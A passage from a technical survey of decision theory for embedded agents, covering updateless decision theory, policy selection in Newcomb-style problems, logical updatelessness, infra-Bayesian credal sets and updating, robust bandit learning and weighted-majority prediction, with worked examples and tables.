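where *f* is a map from inputs to outputs and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the world runs through history *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the map with the highest total and applies it to whatever input it receives.

People call the two rules UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Some of Dai's readers thought UDT 1.0 could handle the example. It can if copy 1 happens to be confident that copy 2 will choose B and copy 2 is confident that copy 1 will choose A, but the rule gives them no reason to hold those beliefs. A later post, *UDT1.01*, compares a UDT 1.0 agent to a player who acts as if its choice were independent of everyone else's, even though it could coordinate with its other selves.

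Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give a version in *Understanding Trust* with one agent and no tie to break. The agent presses a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows which press it is on. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red on the other press will press red on this one too. If it didn't know which press it was on, a single output would cover both presses and it would choose green. Knowing which press it is on is useless in itself, and makes the agent worse off by splitting one choice into two. The agent is again stuck with a locally optimal policy, because changing only one press would reduce its earnings to nothing.

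### Setting the policy and leaving out the observation

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to distinguish choosing a policy from not conditioning on what one has seen, although the two sound alike. In these graphs, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In a mechanised causal graph, every variable also has a parent that fixes how it behaves. For the agent's action, that parent is the agent's policy.

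In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy affects both the action and the prediction, but the action does not affect the prediction. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if the action were different, which means cutting the link between policy and action and leaving the prediction unchanged. If the agent instead asks what would happen under a different policy, both the action and the prediction change, and taking one box is better.

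This is only half of what the agent needs, as a version of the problem with two transparent boxes shows. The predictor has put in the million only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. An agent that conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes even if it compares whole policies, because no policy can make the million disappear. An agent that ignores what it sees but considers changing only its action also takes both, because the action has no effect on the prediction. An agent takes one box only if it chooses a policy and leaves the observation out of the calculation. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million is worth $990,010 on average, and a policy of always taking both is worth $11,000.

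The predictor in this problem must forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation. If she instead forecast what the agent would actually do, an agent could make every forecast wrong by planning to take one box only when the million was missing.

MacDermott and colleagues add a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

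| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **Causal** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless evidential** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless causal** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Functional** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless causal agent defects against its copy because its policy has no physical influence on the copy's policy. An updateless functional agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, so it expects its copy to make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein found the same problem with causal reasoning in a harder version of the blackmail case, where the blackmailer already has the agent's original source code. An agent that counts only physical effects sees no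 way to influence a prediction based on that code, so it gives in.

Functional decision theory also has a serious gap. To use it, an agent must know what else would change if its procedure gave a different output, and MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can yet explain how an agent could learn this, even in principle. They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute. An agent using it needs to know only the correlations between policies and results, and the two theories seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

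### What trial and error can reach

An agent might avoid this theory and learn from experience which choices work best. Bell and colleagues studied how well this works, motivated by the case of self-driving cars. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may look better because it causes fewer accidents. But once many cars always drive carefully and people know it, other drivers start cutting them off. The experiment didn't measure this effect of changing the policy because it only compared actions under one policy.

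Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy, keeps trying every action, and ends up with accurate estimates, the policy must be ratifiable. This means that every action the policy ever takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the environment is responding to that same policy.

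Always taking one box in Newcomb's problem fails this test. When the opaque box is always full, taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 15. A learner that usually takes one box will eventually try both, find that this is worth more, and do it more often. The opaque box is then full less often, but taking both still looks worth 5 more at every stage. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which is worth 5, while the best policy, always taking one box, is worth 10. In Death in Damascus, the even mixture is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one.

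The driver's best plan was locally optimal because his policy affected his payoff only through what he did at the exits. In Newcomb's problem, the policy also affects the payoff through the prediction, and estimates of separate actions cannot include that effect. A learner that stops experimenting may still take one box forever, because it never finds out what taking both would earn.

A learner may also fail to reach a ratifiable policy, although Bell and colleagues prove that one exists whenever small changes in the policy produce only small changes in the environment. A common type of learner takes the action that currently looks best, apart from occasional experiments. In the Damascus problem it never settles, because it never chooses the two cities with equal probability. Another type, called softmax, makes an action gradually more likely as its estimated value rises. In simulations of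 a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, softmax reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, as long as its choices became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners never settle.

### Thinking also produces observations

So far it has been obvious what counts as an observation. The agent sees tails, or a full box, and sets that aside when choosing a policy. But the agent also has to calculate which policy is best, and the results change its beliefs just as seeing how a coin landed does.

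Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. She asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even she pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent might give each case a probability of one half and decide to pay. It may then calculate the digit and find that it is odd. To be updateless about the digit, the agent must rely on the beliefs it had before the calculation. But an agent that has done no calculations has no sensible beliefs about which policies are good. It could try to plan in advance for every result its own thinking might produce, but it would then have far more policies to compare, which takes even more thinking.

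Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise that uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action. It then runs the inductor for much longer and gives the results to the program. The agent therefore chooses how to use the later beliefs before it knows what they are.

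In the π problem, the agent chooses to pay as long as the early reasoner can't calculate the digit. The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out exactly what the predictor did. An agent that worked this out before choosing a policy would see the boxes' contents as settled and take both. Demski's agent chooses its policy early, using a calculation the predictor can follow, so it does better by taking one box.

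The updateless view's third success is on a blackmail problem that evidential decision theory gets wrong. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost an agent $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends a letter asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal. But the agent's policy doesn't change the chance of a scandal, and an agent whose policy is to pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without one. Demski's early reasoner compares the two policies and refuses.

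The method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as one of the random experiments by which it learns, so crossing deliberately is safe. But if the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would explode, making the proof's conclusion true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then implies that the agent can find such a proof. Demski sketches an argument that the agent will eventually cross only as an experiment, even if its early beliefs were good.

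There is also no principled way to decide how long the early run should last. If it is too long, the agent already knows the digit, but if it is too short, the agent's beliefs are unreliable and it may commit to a foolish policy. Demski called the method a "dirty hack" for this reason, while maintaining that it cleanly solved more problems than any other hack known at the time.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a later post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, asks whether an agent should want to be updateless about mathematics. The predictor has to imagine that a digit of π is different while the rest of mathematics stays the same. But a capable agent may calculate π in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and the predictor would have to falsify every result. If she misses any, the imagined agent will notice that something is wrong. Whether she rewards an agent then depends on how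 it does arithmetic as well as on what it would do, which the post considers unfair.

The post recommends learning everything that the predictor holds fixed, and only then choosing a policy. Suppose she pays $2 on heads to an agent that would pay her $1 on tails. The agent can first look at a signal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Heads has a probability of 75% after a good signal and 25% after a bad one. Always agreeing to pay is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. Agreeing only after a good signal is worth

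½ × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625,

so the agent should look. This assumes that when the predictor imagines the coin landing the other way, she leaves the signal as it was. If she changes the signal too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a mugging with a coin of unknown bias and some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should learn from them. If she averages over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore them. In these examples, the updateless view is much less extreme than it first appears, because the agent ignores only the information that the predictor also leaves out. But the agent has to know what the predictor leaves out, and it is often unclear what leaving out a mathematical fact would mean.

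The main results of *Understanding Trust* concern whether an updateless agent would want to rewrite its own decision procedure. A UDT 1.1 agent would not, as long as only its outward behaviour matters. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself produces the same behaviour as some policy in which it does not, so it cannot be strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, which leaves no later self for the agent to trust. A realistic agent must do some new thinking in each situation.

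A UDT 1.0 agent does think afresh each time, and they prove a similar result for it under much stronger assumptions. The agent must not face coordination problems like the one with the two copies, and any rewriting may change only one entry in the policy. The agent must also judge the value of its later choices as well as if it already knew them, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

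*Understanding Trust* offers these theorems as sketches, and only conjectures that something similar holds for agents that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs. One obstacle is deciding what counts as an observation. The paper suggests using the agent's entire state of belief, but a description of that state is much longer than any statement to which a logical inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to handle this length. Demski and Martín Soto published a version of UDT for such agents in 2023, but *Understanding Trust* describes the result as not very good.

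### Plans that cannot be ranked

The philosopher John Pollock raised a different difficulty, which applies even to an agent that never meets a predictor. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) agrees that choosing actions one at a time is a mistake. His example is an agent that must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. Taking both loads at once risks damaging the springs, but may still be better than taking only the gold or only the silver. The best plan is to make two trips, but an agent that compares single trips will never choose the gold trip, because it makes sense only as part of a plan that includes the silver trip.

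Choosing a plan before observing doesn't mean the agent should look for the best one. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is closer. Delivering to the first office is better than delivering to the second. But delivering to the second and then recharging is better than only delivering to the first, and delivering to the first and then recharging is better still. Almost any plan can be improved by adding a step towards some unrelated goal, so an agent that may adopt only a plan with no better alternative will hardly ever adopt one.

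The ranking would stop shifting if each plan covered the rest of the agent's existence. Like Savage, Pollock rejects this because no real agent could construct such a plan. He adds that general rules could cover many situations at once, but thinks it preposterous that they could cover all of them.

Pollock suggests that the agent keep a master plan of everything it currently intends to do, and change it whenever it finds a change that raises the plan's expected utility. Sometimes it must make several changes together, as when it replaces the single overloaded trip with two separate ones. The agent never finishes revising the plan, and it acts on the best version it has found so far.

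None of this affects the calculation in counterfactual mugging, which has only two policies to compare and where Pollock accepts that choosing the better one makes sense. But it does count against extending the updateless view to an agent's whole life. Under his alternative, the agent judges each change to its master plan by its current beliefs, so it isn't updateless. If the plan includes paying $100 on tails, then once the coin has landed tails, deleting that step raises the plan's expected utility by $100.

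## Infra-Bayesianism: choose a policy against a set of models

In the examples so far, the possibilities the agent considered always included the true situation, down to how any predictor worked. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, replaces it with a much weaker one. The agent's hypotheses describe only part of the world, and it scores each whole policy by the worst case that a hypothesis allows.

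### When none of the hypotheses is true

An agent that is part of its environment is too small to hold a full model of it, as Demski and Garrabrant observed. Other agents add a difficulty that Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may fall outside it, and if Bob uses one that does, Alice's assumption about him is false. Nobody has yet found a general and natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against its members.

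A false assumption about one part of the world can also distort an agent's beliefs about another part, as Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day, which is 1 with probability 0.6 on even days and 1/3 on odd days. The agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, the probability is 0.6 on even days and 0.5 on odd days. Under the second, it is 0.5 on even days and 0.3 on odd days.

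Neither hypothesis is true, but the second is much closer to the truth on odd days. After 200 days of each kind, the evidence typically favours it by almost 900 to 1. The agent is then nearly certain that the bits on even days are fair coin tosses, although its first hypothesis was exactly right about them.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the hypothesis that the bit is 1 with probability 0.6 on even days and make no claim about odd days. This hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution that fits the claim about even days. The true environment is in the set, even though the agent could not describe it. If the agent bets on 1 every even day, it can expect to win 60% of those bets whatever happens on odd days.

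Filan asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy replied that averaging produces a single prior again, and a Bayesian agent generally has guarantees only for environments that its prior covers. With the worst-case rule, the agent is guaranteed at least the worst-case score in every environment in the set.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cooks and cleans. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them. People are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did earlier, so the robot models their behaviour with a set of probability distributions.

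An agent can have several hypotheses of this kind and weight them with an ordinary prior. If hypothesis *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and credal set *C*ᵢ, then policy *π* is worth

V(*π*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (min over *p* in *C*ᵢ of the expected utility of *π* under *p*).

The agent therefore assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Suppose it gives a weight of 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Every policy has the same terrible worst case under that hypothesis, so including it lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead put all its hypotheses into one credal set without weights, every policy would get that same terrible score, and the agent would have no basis for choosing.

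The true environment must still fit at least one hypothesis. This is easier to satisfy when the hypotheses leave more open, but the guarantees are then weaker. For example, every environment fits the hypothesis that anything could happen, so an agent with only that hypothesis has no guarantee about how well its policy will do.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent with a credal set may abandon its plan after an observation, because the worst distribution for an option can change. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) illustrates this with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 1 without betting. Otherwise, the agent must bet on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is correct.

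Before the draw, an agent that plans to bet on black has a guaranteed chance of 2/3, because it will win if the ball is black or yellow. An agent that plans to bet on red will win if the ball is red or yellow. There may be no yellow balls, so its guaranteed chance is only 1/3, which makes betting on black the better plan.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Suppose it conditions every distribution in its credal set separately. If the chance of black was *β* before the draw, the chance of red is now

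(1/3) / (1/3 + *β*),

which lies between 1/3 and 1, because *β* can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth nothing, so the agent switches to red.

The agent switches because conditioning discards the yellow balls. Black is a bad bet if there are few black balls, but in that case there were many yellow ones, so the agent had a good chance of winning outright. It accounted for that chance when it made the plan.

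Kosoy and Appel's solution is to keep a record of what the agent would have won on the branches that an observation rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the definitions for the finite case. An affine measure is a pair (*λμ*, *b*), where *μ* is a probability distribution over histories, *λ* is a scale factor and *b* is an offset. Neither *λ* nor *b* can be negative. The value of a payoff function *f* under this measure is

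*λ* E_*μ*[*f*] + *b*.

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and the agent's value for *f* is the lowest that any measure in the set gives. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every *λ* is 1 and every *b* is 0.

When the agent observes an event *L*, it replaces each affine measure as follows:

(*λμ*, *b*) → (*λμL*, *b* + *λμ*((1 − *L*)*g*)).

Here *L* equals 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and *g* is the payoff the agent would have received on each history. The agent keeps the probabilities of the histories that fit, without rescaling them to sum to one, and adds the expected payoff from the ruled-out histories to the offset.

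In the urn, the ruled-out branch is yellow, which would have paid 1, so the offset equals the chance of yellow.

| Chance of black before the draw | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **1/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **2/3** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
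| **Lowest value** | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent still prefers black, and its guarantees are the same as before the draw, because each value in the table is the expected payoff of the original policy, split into a part that is still open and a part that is settled. A final step shifts and rescales the values so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1. The values here already meet this condition, and the step does not change how the agent ranks its options. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

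The agent's choice now depends on a prize it can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, all the offsets would be 0. Red would then be worth 1/3 and black 0, so the agent would bet on red, even though the urn, the observation and the remaining bets would be the same. People disagree about whether a rational agent should care about the lost prize.

Economists knew about this kind of rule before Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy told Filan that a paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler had already used an equivalent rule, described as an ordering of policies and without affine measures. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) derived such rules from axioms. Pires explains that the agent's updated preferences depend on what it assumes would have happened otherwise. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a pessimistic version in which the agent assumes it has just missed the best possible prize.

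That assumption is true in the urn when yellow pays 1. Under their version, the agent then keeps only the distributions that made the observation most likely, and conditions those on the observation. Only the distribution with no yellow balls remains, which makes red worth 1/3 and black worth 2/3, as in the table. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* proposes rules that preserve plans for other models of ambiguity aversion.

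### Rewarding the agent for wrong predictions

The environments in a credal set normally react to what the agent does, but a predictor reacts to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore include a separate environment for each possible prediction, and give the agent an infinite reward if it ever acts contrary to the prediction. They call this the Nirvana trick. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it gives the following payoffs.

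| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent ignores the environments in which the prediction is wrong. It compares $1 million with $1,000 and takes one box. In counterfactual mugging, the infinite reward works together with the offset. After the coin lands tails, an agent that pays still has half of the $10,000 from the heads branch in its offset, which outweighs half of the $100 it pays.

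For Newcomb's problem, it is fair to object that this trick builds in the answer. Anyone who crosses out the two infinite entries and chooses the better of the other two will also take one box, as an evidential decision theorist with complete trust in the predictor does. The trick is more useful for translating a problem in which the environment reacts to the policy into a set of environments that react only to actions. The agent can then use the same scoring and updating rules as for any other problem. But somebody must first decide what counts as a wrong prediction. The translation also depends on the worst-case rule, since an agent that averaged over the environments would pursue the infinite reward.

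The trick fails when a wrong prediction is never tested. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the predictor is perfect, and the agent plans to leave the $1,000 if it sees the million. In one of the environments, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes if it sees the million, and so leaves the million out. The agent never sees the million, so it can't prove the prediction wrong and receives no infinite reward. Its plan therefore guarantees only $1,000, the same as always taking both boxes.

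A small chance of error solves this. If the predictor mistakenly puts in the million 1% of the time, an agent in the environment with the wrong prediction has a 1% chance of contradicting it, which makes that environment infinitely good. The worst case is now the environment with the right prediction, where the plan is worth $990,010.

In Kosoy and Appel's original theory, policies are always deterministic, partly because the infinite-reward version of the trick fails for random ones. To toss a coin, an agent must use a device in the environment and act on the result. This treats the coin as another input, as some writers did with the absent-minded driver. It also allows for coins that are biased, missing or visible to a predictor.

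### Learning when the adversary moves second

So far the agent has known which hypothesis is true. To study how it could learn this, Kosoy and later Appel used robust bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm ordinarily has a fixed distribution of payoffs, but in the robust version each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm.

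Kosoy and Pathak describe the protocol as a game in which an adversary first picks the true hypothesis, *h*\*, from a class that the learner knows. In each round, the learner picks an arm *x*, and the adversary then picks any distribution that *h*\* allows for that arm. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The adversary moves after seeing which arm the learner chose, so randomising doesn't protect the learner. In the matching problem, the fair coin's guarantee would fall from 5 to 0 if the adversary could set the state after seeing the action. In a robust bandit problem with a known hypothesis, randomising only averages the guarantees of the individual arms, so the best single arm does at least as well. A learner that doesn't yet know the hypothesis may still have reason to randomise.

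If *v*\*(*x*) is the lowest expected reward that *h*\* allows for arm *x*, and V\* is the highest of these across all arms, then the learner's regret after *T* rounds is

R_T = *T* × V\* − (expected total reward).

The benchmark is the guaranteed reward of an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. Suppose the true hypothesis is that arm 1 gives an average reward of at least 0.6 and arm 2 at least 0.3, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 600. If the actual averages are 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, a learner that always picks arm 1 has no regret, although it gets 300 less reward than it could have.

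A richer class of hypotheses reduces this problem. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret on all of them must come close to the highest of their benchmarks. If the class also includes the hypothesis that arm 2 yields at least 0.85, the learner must average about 0.85 in the long run. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner exploits a non-hostile environment if one of the learner's hypotheses describes the opportunity.

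This benchmark replaces the usual one, the best action in hindsight, because regret against the usual one must grow exponentially with the length of the episode in some problems where each episode has several steps. In this framework, a single "action" can be a whole policy for an episode, and the outcome is everything that happens during that episode.

The learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray from what that hypothesis allows. Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money if the forecasts predict too much reward. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. This prevents any bettor from winning indefinitely, so the forecasts cannot stray far from a true hypothesis for long. The learner then chooses probabilities for its actions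 that limit its regret under the hypotheses it cannot yet distinguish from the forecast.

With this approach, Appel and Kosoy improved the known regret bounds for two kinds of problem. For robust linear bandits, the bound grows with the square root of *T*, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy had already proved a bound with this growth rate, but the new one is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. For episodes with a fixed number of states and actions, the new bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the best earlier bound grew with its 2/3 power. For a million episodes, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

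Earlier work on the ordinary, non-robust version had drawn at random between whole policies (a mixed strategy). In their second result, Appel and Kosoy also show that the learner can instead use one policy in each episode, and that policy may itself randomise at each step (a behavioural strategy).

### How much a learner can compute

These bounds don't limit how long the learner takes to calculate its next move, and Appel and Kosoy's method is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. For example, an outcome might be two numbers, where the arm fixes their average sum and the adversary decides how to divide it between them. The solutions to the equations must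 also pass through the inside of the ball of outcomes, not just touch or nearly touch its edge.

The learner represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible as an ellipsoid, which starts small. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid. This choice is optimistic because the learner ignores bad outcomes it has not yet had reason to consider. It plays the arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

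With blocks of *n* rounds, only about log *n* blocks lead to an enlargement, and each of these can cost regret of order *n*. Every other block costs about √*n*, because averaging over *n* rounds leaves an error of about 1/√*n* per round. The total is roughly

*n* log *n* + *T*/√*n*,

which is lowest when *n* is about *T* to the power 2/3, and regret then grows with the same power. The learner can do better by ending a block as soon as the outcomes stray far enough from the ellipsoid. This reduces regret to order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, while the computing time stays polynomial. No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit is already known. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the improvement to √*T*, which it found from their notes. Neither version of the learner tosses a coin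 to choose an arm.

Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, letting the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat sides), or allowing slightly more complicated equations. A simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and it is a common shape because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form one. With any of these changes, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

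If the arms form a simplex and the outcomes still form a ball, the problem remains easy because randomising between the corners is at least as good as choosing any arm in between. The learner can therefore use a standard randomised method for finitely many arms.

The theory was meant for agents too small to model their world, so computing time matters. The efficient guarantee so far covers only one narrow class of problems.

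### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the program stores only its corners, because the worst case always occurs at one of them and updating never creates new ones. With a single affine measure, the agent's results exactly matched a Bayesian agent's in four ordinary bandit problems.

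They then tested it on a bandit with two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round. The agent was given only the range of each chance, 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. It always picked arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4. Mixing the arms could not improve on this, because both chances can be at their lowest at once. The agent would also have kept picking arm 2 however often arm 1 gave more reward, since past rounds reveal nothing about the next.

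Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some picked arm 1. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would pick arm 2 as well. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals do not determine, but not that a sensible prior leads to a worse choice.

Aryal and colleagues report their results as regret against the better arm, and by that standard choosing between the arms at random would do better than always picking either one. Always picking arm 2 gives a regret of up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, and always picking arm 1 gives up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These are the same margins as in Manski's formula for the health planner, so an agent that picks arm 2 with probability 0.625 has a maximum expected regret of 0.1875 per round. This assumes that the chances are fixed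 before the agent makes its draw.

In Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy in those cases. But the agent started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and could compare whole policies directly, so it had nothing to learn and faced no ambiguity. Any agent that compared policies this way would have done the same.

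The most informative test included a trap. The agent chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. The world was either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but no prior over whether the world was risky. The researchers compared it with greedy Bayesian agents, which always took the action with the highest expected reward, and with Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, which draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

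| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| **99%** | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| **99%** | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| **99%** | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| **99%** | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| **1%** | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
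| **1%** | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| **1%** | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The numbers fit a 1% chance of losing 1,000 on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm then earns 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than the other. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds is therefore the expected regret from pulling the trapped arm once. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times. A single catastrophe would have proved that the world was risky, but at 1% per pull the first one often takes dozens of pulls to occur. Randomising through Thompson sampling hardly helped.

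In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent almost always avoided the better arm because that arm might have been trapped. It also couldn't learn that the world was safe, because the worse arm behaves the same in both kinds of world.

A Bayesian can avoid the trap even with an inaccurate prior. If it gives a risky world probability *r* and knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10*r* and the other has an expected reward of 0.3. It will choose the safer arm whenever *r* is above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage therefore came from comparing it with a Bayesian that was almost sure a world was safe when that world was almost certainly risky.

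The Bayesians' hypotheses also included the true world in every run of this test, though with a badly chosen probability, so the experiment did not test the failure of realizability that motivates the theory. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and cannot yet plan over several steps under Knightian uncertainty, and that its regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

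## Does an unpredictable sequence call for a prior or a guarantee?

An agent that plays the matching problem repeatedly is predicting a sequence. Each round it names A or B, then sees the state. If it has a good prior over sequences, it should name the more likely letter each time. Without one, it can look for a rule guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best of several simple predictors, whatever the sequence. Only the guarantee requires the agent to randomize, and Bayesians disagree with proponents of worst-case analysis about which approach to take.

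Suppose the agent's rule is deterministic and an opponent who knows the rule sets the states. Before each round, the opponent runs the rule on the history so far to find out whether the agent will name A or B, then picks the other letter. After *T* rounds the agent has made *T* mistakes. If one predictor always names A and another always names B, exactly one of them is wrong in each round, so the better of the two has made at most *T*/2 mistakes. The opponent can use this strategy against any deterministic rule, including a Bayesian's.

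An agent that guesses by tossing a fair coin the opponent can't predict expects only *T*/2 mistakes. But it expects just as many on a sequence of all A's, so it needs a rule that learns as well as randomizes.

### Following the best expert

The usual starting point is Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains it with proofs taken from a survey by Avrim Blum. The learner consults *n* "experts", which can be people, programs or fixed rules such as "always A", and assumes nothing about how good they are or where the sequence comes from.

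Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner adds up the weights of the experts that predict each letter and names the letter with the larger total. Once it sees the state, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. The randomised version uses the same weights, but names each letter with probability proportional to its total.

In a run with three experts, expert 1 always predicts A, expert 2 always predicts B, and expert 3 predicts A first and then whatever the previous state was.

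| Round | Weights of experts 1, 2, 3 | Weight behind A | Weight behind B | Majority names | State | Chance that the randomised version is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | A | B | 0.67 |
| **2** | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | B | B | 0.25 |
| **3** | 1/4, 1, 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | B | B | 0.14 |
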